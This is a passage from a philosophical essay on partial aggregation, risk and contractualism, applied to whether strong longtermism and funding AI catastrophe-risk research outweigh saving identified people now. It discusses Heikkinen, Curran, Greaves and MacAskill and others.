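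Tomlin also doubts that the rule applies to most health budgets. Suppose a hospital has $1 million. Two patients need life-saving operations at $500,000 each, and a billion people need headache pills at a tenth of a cent each. The hospital could help any two of these people, so no two of them are in competition, and a rule for competing claims gives no answer. Comparing every claim with the strongest one would not help much. If the hospital can save a dying patient cheaply, it makes little sense to keep ignoring milder complaints for her sake once she is safe.

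### Combining choices

Horton (2018), in *Always Aggregate*, argued that all partially aggregative views face a dilemma. Hart (2024), in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, uses two hospital wards to show how some ways of matching claims run into it. The first ward has one dying patient, and the second has 1,000 people who will each lose a finger. Lost fingers are irrelevant when a life is at stake, so we help the first ward. Then 100 people facing paraplegia join the first ward, and five people who will each lose a limb join the second. Hart assumes that four limbs balance a life and four fingers balance one case of paraplegia. If we match the limbs with the death and the fingers with the paraplegias, the second ward's claims outweigh the first's in both comparisons. On this matching, we should switch to the second ward, even though the first has gained more people, with stronger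 claims, than the second.

Hart agrees with Horton that this is absurd, but thinks a partially aggregative view can avoid it by staying with the first ward. The other half of the dilemma appears when we split the same claims into two smaller choices.

| How we split the claims | One choice | The other choice |
|---|---|---|
| First way | One death outweighs 1,000 fingers | 100 paraplegias outweigh five limbs |
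| Second way | Five limbs outweigh one death | 1,000 fingers outweigh 100 paraplegias |

Both verdicts favour the first ward if we split the claims the first way, and the second ward if we split them the second way. Whichever ward we help, we go against one pair of verdicts. Hart concludes that no partially aggregative view can escape this, but denies that it refutes such views, because things often have a different value in combination. A football team can have the better player in every position and still lose to a team that plays well together. Similarly, on a partially aggregative view, lost fingers count differently when a death is also at stake.

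This defence seems fair when we make a single decision about both wards, but it is less reassuring when the choices come one after another, as in a case from Wu's *Aggregation and Reductio* (2021). Suppose that 20 arms outweigh a life, 20 fingers outweigh an arm, and no number of fingers outweighs a life. On Monday a rescuer can save two lives or 40 arms, on Tuesday 80 arms or 1,600 fingers, and on Wednesday 3,200 fingers or one life. If he follows these judgments each day, he saves 40 arms, 1,600 fingers and one life. If he had made the opposite choice each day, he would have saved twice as many of each.

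### Many tiny risks

In *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, Horton (2020) had already found this sort of conflict in cases of risk. In Wu's slightly modified version, you can cure a stranger's headache by snapping your fingers, with a one in a zillion chance of killing someone else. You should surely do it, just as you may drive to buy someone aspirin. But if snapping your fingers would cure a zillion headaches and certainly kill one random person out of another zillion, partial aggregation seems to forbid it.

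Partial aggregation runs into trouble in a corridor with a zillion buttons. Each button cures one person's headache and gives another person a ticket in a lottery with a zillion tickets. Anyone who holds the winning ticket at the end dies. Each press seems just like the first case, so you should press every button. But pressing them all seems just like the second case, so partial aggregation forbids it.

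*Great harms from small benefits grow* (Norcross 1998) argues that one death is better than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of death, and that those risks are better than five million headaches. *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance* (Dougherty 2013) argues that we cannot consistently accept tiny risks of death to cure headaches while refusing to let someone die to cure a great many headaches.

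Wu replies that a series of individually right choices can lead to an outcome it would be wrong to choose directly. Suppose you like coffee and tea in such different ways that an extra dollar would not settle the choice. You may turn down coffee and a dollar for tea on Monday, then turn down tea and a dollar for coffee on Tuesday. But the opposite choices would have given you the same two drinks and two more dollars. The same can happen with duties. Perhaps you must always bear one more second of pain to spare a hundred people an hour of it, but need not bear the decades of pain that those seconds could add up to.

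These examples show that Horton's argument relies on principles that fail elsewhere, but they do little to defend the rescuer's choices over the week. The drinker was free to take the dollars, and the limit on bearing pain comes from what you would have to give up, whereas the rescuer gives up nothing. A supporter of partial aggregation could answer that anyone who knows what is coming should judge the choices together, but this gives no clear guidance to someone who does not know how many buttons lie ahead.

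### Known and unknown victims

Whether the corridor is a problem also depends on how we measure the claims of people who face a risk. We can judge a risky choice *ex ante*, by how it changes each identified person's prospects, or *ex post*, by the losses that someone or other would suffer in each possible outcome, discounted for their improbability. Curran explains the difference by how we pick people out. Ex ante, we might consider a person by name, and ex post, we might consider "the person who would die if not treated", whoever that turns out to be.

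In Horton's second case, each person in danger has only a one in a zillion chance of dying. Ex ante, none of them has a claim as strong as a headache sufferer's, so you may snap your fingers after all, and the conflict disappears. Ex post, however, one person will certainly die, and that person has a full claim to life even though nobody knows who it is.

Johann Frick defended the ex ante approach with an argument about vaccines, which Heikkinen (2022) presents with simplified numbers in *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views*. A million children will die of a disease unless we give them all the same vaccine. Vaccine A will fail to save 10,000 of them, and we don't know which. Vaccine B protects everyone from the disease but kills the 10,000 children who carry a certain gene, and we know who they are.

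With vaccine A, every child has a 1 per cent risk of death. With vaccine B, the 10,000 carriers will certainly die and the other 990,000 children are safe. A carrier's chance of survival is therefore 99 percentage points higher with A, while any other child's is only one point higher with B. If we added up these differences, the two sides would balance, since 10,000 times 99 equals 990,000 times one. But each carrier has a far stronger claim than any other child, so on the ex ante reading we should choose A, which seems right. Ex post, the vaccines are equally good, because 10,000 children die either way and each of them loses as much.

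Unlike the ex ante reading, the ex post reading accounts for the fact that the children whom vaccine A fails will die, just as the carriers would have. Our not knowing who they are does not make their loss any smaller. Heikkinen assumes that we cannot learn more about who will die, and notes that the ex ante reading may run into problems without this assumption. For instance, if a blood test could identify the children whom vaccine A would fail, their claims would be as strong as the carriers', although the number of deaths would be the same.

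Frick, as Heikkinen reports, treats the strongest individual claim as only part of what makes an act right or wrong. Suppose we can either save one identified child from certain death or remove a 1 per cent risk of death from each of a million others. Ex ante, the single child has by far the strongest claim. If we always put the strongest claim first, we would save that child and let about 10,000 others die, and we would have to do the same however many unknown children were in danger. On Frick's view, the 10,000 expected deaths can outweigh the single child's claim, while the carriers' claims can still determine the choice between two vaccines that would kill equally many children.

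## Anti-aggregative views and extinction-scale stakes, 2019 to 2026

People who want extinction-scale stakes to dominate our priorities often start by arguing that our concern does not grow in proportion to the number of victims, and that we should correct this bias. *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 2010) reports the best-known evidence, a survey in which people offered about as much money to protect a small number of birds as to protect a far larger number.

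A finding like this cannot refute Taurek. He considered the numbers and gave reasons for ignoring them, so calling his view a bias assumes that those reasons are bad. The charge doesn't apply to most of his critics' views, because in this dispute only Taurek and his followers hold that additional, equally bad deaths count for nothing. Kamm, Scanlon and Voorhoeve would all save a million people rather than one. If their views stop extinction risk from dominating, it must be because each person stands to gain little from our efforts, or because the gain is unlikely.

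### From vast stakes to duty

The philosophical case for letting the stakes decide is strong longtermism, the thesis that in many important decisions, the option that is best for the very long-run future is the best overall and the one we ought to choose. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill first circulated their argument for it in 2019, and their paper is now a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), which Greaves edited with Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad. Curran reports that they expect at least 100 trillion people to live in the future and think a quadrillion is a more reasonable estimate. They begin by arguing that, with so many people to come, even a tiny chance of improving their lives may be worth more, in expectation, than anything we could do for people today.

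It doesn't follow that we have a duty to take that chance. To get there, Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, add a "stakes-sensitivity argument":

1. When a great deal of value is at stake, and no serious moral prohibition or major personal sacrifice stands in the way, we ought to choose an option that is close to the best.
2. The most important decisions we face today are like this.
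3. Therefore, in those decisions, we ought to choose an option that is close to the best.

Greaves and MacAskill now allow that torture might be wrong, and that a parent might be permitted to save her own child, whatever the stakes. This is more cautious than their 2019 version, in which prohibitions and personal permissions lost their force once the stakes were high enough.

Heikkinen thinks the first premise owes its appeal to examples in which the high stakes include strong individual claims. We should lie to a murderer to save ten people, but each of the ten has a much stronger claim to be saved than the murderer has to hear the truth. Suppose instead that we could prevent every broken fingernail in the history of the universe by leaving one person to die. With enough fingernails, the stakes would be enormous, and the premise would imply that we should let the person die. Anyone with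 an anti-aggregative view will want to know how the stakes are divided among people before agreeing that a large total creates a duty.

*In defense of stakes sensitivity* offers a softer version, on which we can have decisive reason to choose the best option even if we don't call it a duty. This helps against someone who says that we may ignore the far future, but not against Heikkinen, who warns that choosing the longtermist option may be impermissible when somebody else has a stronger claim.

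### Small benefits and small chances

Heikkinen describes two kinds of choice in which this could happen. In the first, Lisa must spend a $1 million bequest on medical treatment in the United States. She can save one person's life now, or set up a foundation that will treat the minor ailments of at least a million people over hundreds of years. Strong longtermism favours the foundation, but on any anti-aggregative view Lisa should save the life.

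Greaves and MacAskill could reply that they are mainly interested in money that we may spend on any cause. But Heikkinen suspects that the survival of humanity is rather like Lisa's foundation. Being brought into existence may benefit a person, but probably less than escaping extreme poverty would. If so, preventing extinction moderately benefits each of a vast number of people, while others now have more urgent claims. This comparison considers only the people who would never be born and leaves out those the catastrophe would kill.

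The second choice involves risk. Sarah can give $1 million to GiveDirectly, which would make a real difference to about a thousand very poor households, or to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose work on AI has a tiny chance of greatly helping an enormous number of future people. Ex ante, each household has a far stronger claim than any future person, so Heikkinen thinks the most plausible anti-aggregative views favour GiveDirectly.

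He stipulates in a footnote that the AI donation has a higher expected value, but not an overwhelmingly higher one, because he follows Frick in treating the strongest claim as only one consideration among others. Longtermists say that the difference usually is overwhelming. If they are right, Frick's view might support their position, and Sarah's case is a problem for them only on views that always put the strongest claim first.

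### Ten patients or a hundred million people

Curran's case uses smaller numbers. Arthur, a philanthropist, can either pay for a treatment that will almost certainly save ten patients who would otherwise die or fund AI security research. A country of 100 million people faces a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal AI catastrophe within their lifetimes, and his donation would halve this risk to five in ten million. The research would therefore save fifty lives in expectation (100 million times the reduction of five in ten million). Curran argues that all four kinds of anti-aggregative view nonetheless favour the patients.

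Treatment raises each patient's ex ante chance of survival from almost zero to almost one. Research raises each citizen's by five in ten million, so a patient's claim is about two million times as strong. A non-aggregative view therefore favours the patients no matter how many citizens there are.

A partially aggregative view can add up the citizens' claims only if they are relevant to the patients'. Curran turns Voorhoeve's account of relevance into a condition she calls the Sacrifice Test, under which a weaker claim is relevant to a stronger one only if the person with the weaker claim could permissibly put himself first. She imagines Harry, who sees a child choking on the far side of a fairly dangerous road. Crossing carries a very small risk that a car will kill him, but he must still cross. Like headaches, small risks of death therefore fail the test when somebody else is very likely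 to die.

Harry's duty may not settle as much as Curran thinks, because the test involves small risks taken one at a time, and the disagreement is about whether they matter together. Suppose that 100 million people each had to cross such a road to save the same ten children, each at a five in ten million risk of death. Any one of them would have a duty to cross if he were the only person we asked. But if they all crossed, about fifty would die, and it is much less obvious that we should ask all of them.

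Ex post views seem more likely to favor the research. If every citizen faced a separate risk, about 100 would die without the research and about 50 with it. The research would almost certainly save some people, though nobody could say who. Curran accepts that Arthur should choose the research in that case. But an AI catastrophe would kill either all 100 million citizens or none of them.

| | Separate risks | One shared risk |
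|---|---|---|
| Expected lives saved by the research | 50 | 50 |
| Chance that the research saves anyone | Almost 1 | 5 in 10 million |
| Number of people saved if it does | About 50 | 100 million |

When the risk is shared, there are 100 million possible deaths, and Curran discounts each according to how unlikely the research is to prevent it. That makes each citizen's claim as weak as it was ex ante, so a non-aggregative view again favours the patients. She thinks a partially aggregative view should do the same. Arthur could not tell the ten patients that saving them would result in fifty other deaths, because it would almost certainly result in none. The claims also fail the Sacrifice Test, since no one may let a stranger die to avoid a five-in-ten-million chance of dying in a disaster.

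Curran considers Kacper Kowalczyk's suggestion that we decide which claims are relevant before we discount them, which would reverse this result. One person's death is clearly relevant to another's, so we could add up the citizens' claims, discount the total, and choose the research. Curran answers with the example of a new flight path that would save many passengers time but create a tiny risk of a plane falling on an island's only inhabitant. If we judged relevance first, the passengers' convenience would be irrelevant to his death, and we could never approve the route, however small the risk.

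Curran's own method also has a strange consequence. When the risk is shared, a citizen's claim is equally strong whether the disaster would kill 100 million people or everyone on Earth. Arthur should fund the research if its beneficiaries would otherwise die separately, but not if they would die together, although each of them would lose just as much either way. Curran defends the contrast by saying that expected numbers matter only as a guide to what we can reasonably expect to happen, and so to how we can justify our choices to people. That may be right, but it implies that numbers matter least in the largest disasters.

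Bob Fischer argues in the Rethink Priorities essay *If Contractualism, Then AMF* that contractualists should favour dependable health charities such as the Against Malaria Foundation over work on existential risk.

### Volcanoes and other unlikely disasters

If Curran's reasoning rules out Arthur's research, it also seems to rule out much ordinary public safety work, a problem she raises herself in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*. In her example, a volcano above a city of 10 million people has a 0.05 per cent chance of erupting and killing them all. An engineering project would protect everyone, saving 5,000 lives in expectation, but the money could instead save Donald, who is dying in a faraway city. Contractualism seems to require us to save Donald and leave the city unprotected. Curran agrees that this is very hard to accept.

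Her first answer is that governments can justify a whole programme of disaster prevention even if they cannot justify each project on its own, because by protecting enough places from enough hazards they can expect to save lives somewhere. If every city's risk were 0.05 per cent and the risks were independent, the programme would have to protect about 1,400 cities to have an even chance of saving one. With chances as small as that of Arthur's research, it would take about 1.4 million projects, which is why Curran thinks the same defence will rarely work for typical catastrophic risks.

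She admits that it has other weaknesses. A programme with a 70 per cent chance of saving lives seems well worth having, but on a strictly non-aggregative view, a 70 per cent claim is still outweighed by the claim of someone facing certain death. Partial aggregation could fix this, because claims that strong would surely be relevant. Another weakness is that a useless project could be justified by adding it to a successful programme, as long as it did no harm and cost too little to matter.

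Curran's second answer is that we often know how to protect people from natural disasters. Earthquake-resistant buildings reliably save lives in earthquakes, and the longer they stand, the more likely they are to go through one. But she argues that our efforts to help people in the far future are unlikely to work however long we wait, because we cannot reliably control what happens then.

This distinction fits the far future better than it fits Arthur. His research halves the risk of catastrophe, an impressive result for one donation. The reduction is tiny in absolute terms only because the risk was already tiny, as it was with the volcano. If waiting long enough can justify the engineering project, it is hard to see why it could not also justify research that halves a recurring risk.

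Some catastrophes may also be much more likely than one in a million. Curran replies that people's claims depend on how much we can reduce a risk, not on how large it was, and that we can seldom reduce risks to the far future by much. She allows that we might be fairly sure of helping future people by leaving them money in trust, and that if they will be very badly off, we may have reason to give their claims extra weight. But even reliable help may do little for each person. Bringing human progress forward by five years, for example, might improve each future life only slightly.

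Her reply has less force against near-term dangers that we could greatly reduce. If a government could cut everyone's risk of death by ten percentage points, each person's claim might well be relevant to a patient's. But Greaves and MacAskill's estimate is far lower. They think $1 billion of well-targeted spending would have at least a one in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. A $10,000 donation's proportionate share of that chance is one in ten billion. They concede that chances this small may be a problem for individual donors, but not for society. Heikkinen (2022), in *Evaluating strong longtermism*, similarly concludes that we should read strong longtermism as a view about what states ought to do, not as a guide to private morality.

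Curran still believes both that we must not let a man die to spare any number of train passengers a delay and that we may protect people from catastrophes. She suggests that perhaps no moral theory can consistently allow for both, and she does not say which belief we should give up.

### Voting and fighting

Greaves and MacAskill have a quicker argument that anti-aggregative views go too far. A Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War could improve any other person's prospects by only a tiny amount, and the same is true of someone deciding whether to vote. Yet people have a duty to act in at least some such cases, and the most natural explanation is that so much is at stake overall.

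Heikkinen answers that partially aggregative views exclude small benefits only when a much stronger claim competes with them. You may have a duty to vote, but not if voting means leaving someone to die. He adds that even people who add up everyone's benefits find it hard to explain why a person must vote when one vote will almost certainly change nothing. There may be a civic duty to vote, whatever the benefits.

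In a footnote to the 2021 version of their paper, Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that none of their examples involves giving up a chance to save many identified people. That concession seems to me to defeat the argument as an answer to Curran, because Arthur's ten patients are identified people who will die without his help.

### People already alive

Curran uses Arthur's 100 million citizens to stand for people in the far future, but they are alive now, which matters a great deal to a contractualist. In *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017), the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns asked who could reasonably object to a principle that permits extinction. People who never exist cannot object, because they are not there to lose anything. The end of civilisation or of rational life is not, as such, a loss to any particular person either. Only people alive at the time could object,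 because they might suffer, die early, or despair at knowing that nobody will come after them. If everyone freely chose to have no children and nobody minded the result, a contractualist would find no complaint.

On this account, a catastrophe that killed everyone would still wrong billions of people, but the loss of future generations would add nothing to their objections. This would remove much of the longtermist case for preventing such a catastrophe.

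Counting only existing people does not always favour caution, either. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers when people now alive should want superintelligent AI to arrive. Since they will otherwise die of something else, he compares developing it to risky surgery for a fatal condition. Many of his models favour accepting a high probability of catastrophe, and giving extra weight to the worse off favours moving faster still. He leaves out the impersonal aim of minimising existential risk, which he says would also matter to an overall judgment.

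A contractualist could not simply adopt the timing of AI development that gives people the longest lives on average. Someone who is old or seriously ill may have little to lose from haste, but a healthy child could lose many decades. The child's objection still stands even if others gain more. People also disagree about the odds. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström writes at 58 of the danger that AI will kill him before he is 65, and he finds the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

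### What the patients would have agreed to

Taurek could let numbers matter to existing people without adding up their losses. He thought the Coast Guard captain should follow a policy that all the islanders could have accepted in advance. Curran does not apply this test to Arthur's choice, but the calculation is easy with her figures.

Suppose the ten patients come from the same country of 100 million, and its people must choose between treatment and research before anyone knows who will fall ill. Each person has a 10 in 100 million chance of becoming one of the patients, so choosing treatment cuts her risk of death by 1 in 10 million. Choosing research cuts it by 5 in 10 million, so everyone would choose research to improve her own chances. This reasoning holds even though the catastrophe would kill them all together.

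If nobody knows yet who the patients will be, an ex ante view supports funding the research, because nobody has a stronger claim to treatment than to research. On Curran's ex post method, Arthur should still fund the treatment, because ten people will certainly die without it, whoever they turn out to be, and the research will almost certainly save nobody. Curran mentions that ex post views can reject an option that improves everyone's prospects, and this version of her own case is an example.

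The agreement would not support every attempt to prevent a catastrophe. If the research cut the risk by less than 1 in 10 million, the same people would choose treatment instead. People in the far future cannot take part in the agreement, so it does not support the claim that their numbers should determine our priorities.

Patients who already know they are ill would not agree to fund the research. Those who were healthy when everyone made the choice are like islanders who happened to be in the south when the volcano erupted. We could remind them that the policy had given them better odds. A patient who has been ill since birth is like someone who has always lived in the south. He never had an equal chance of benefiting, so he can reasonably ask why he should accept a bargain that was good only for other people.
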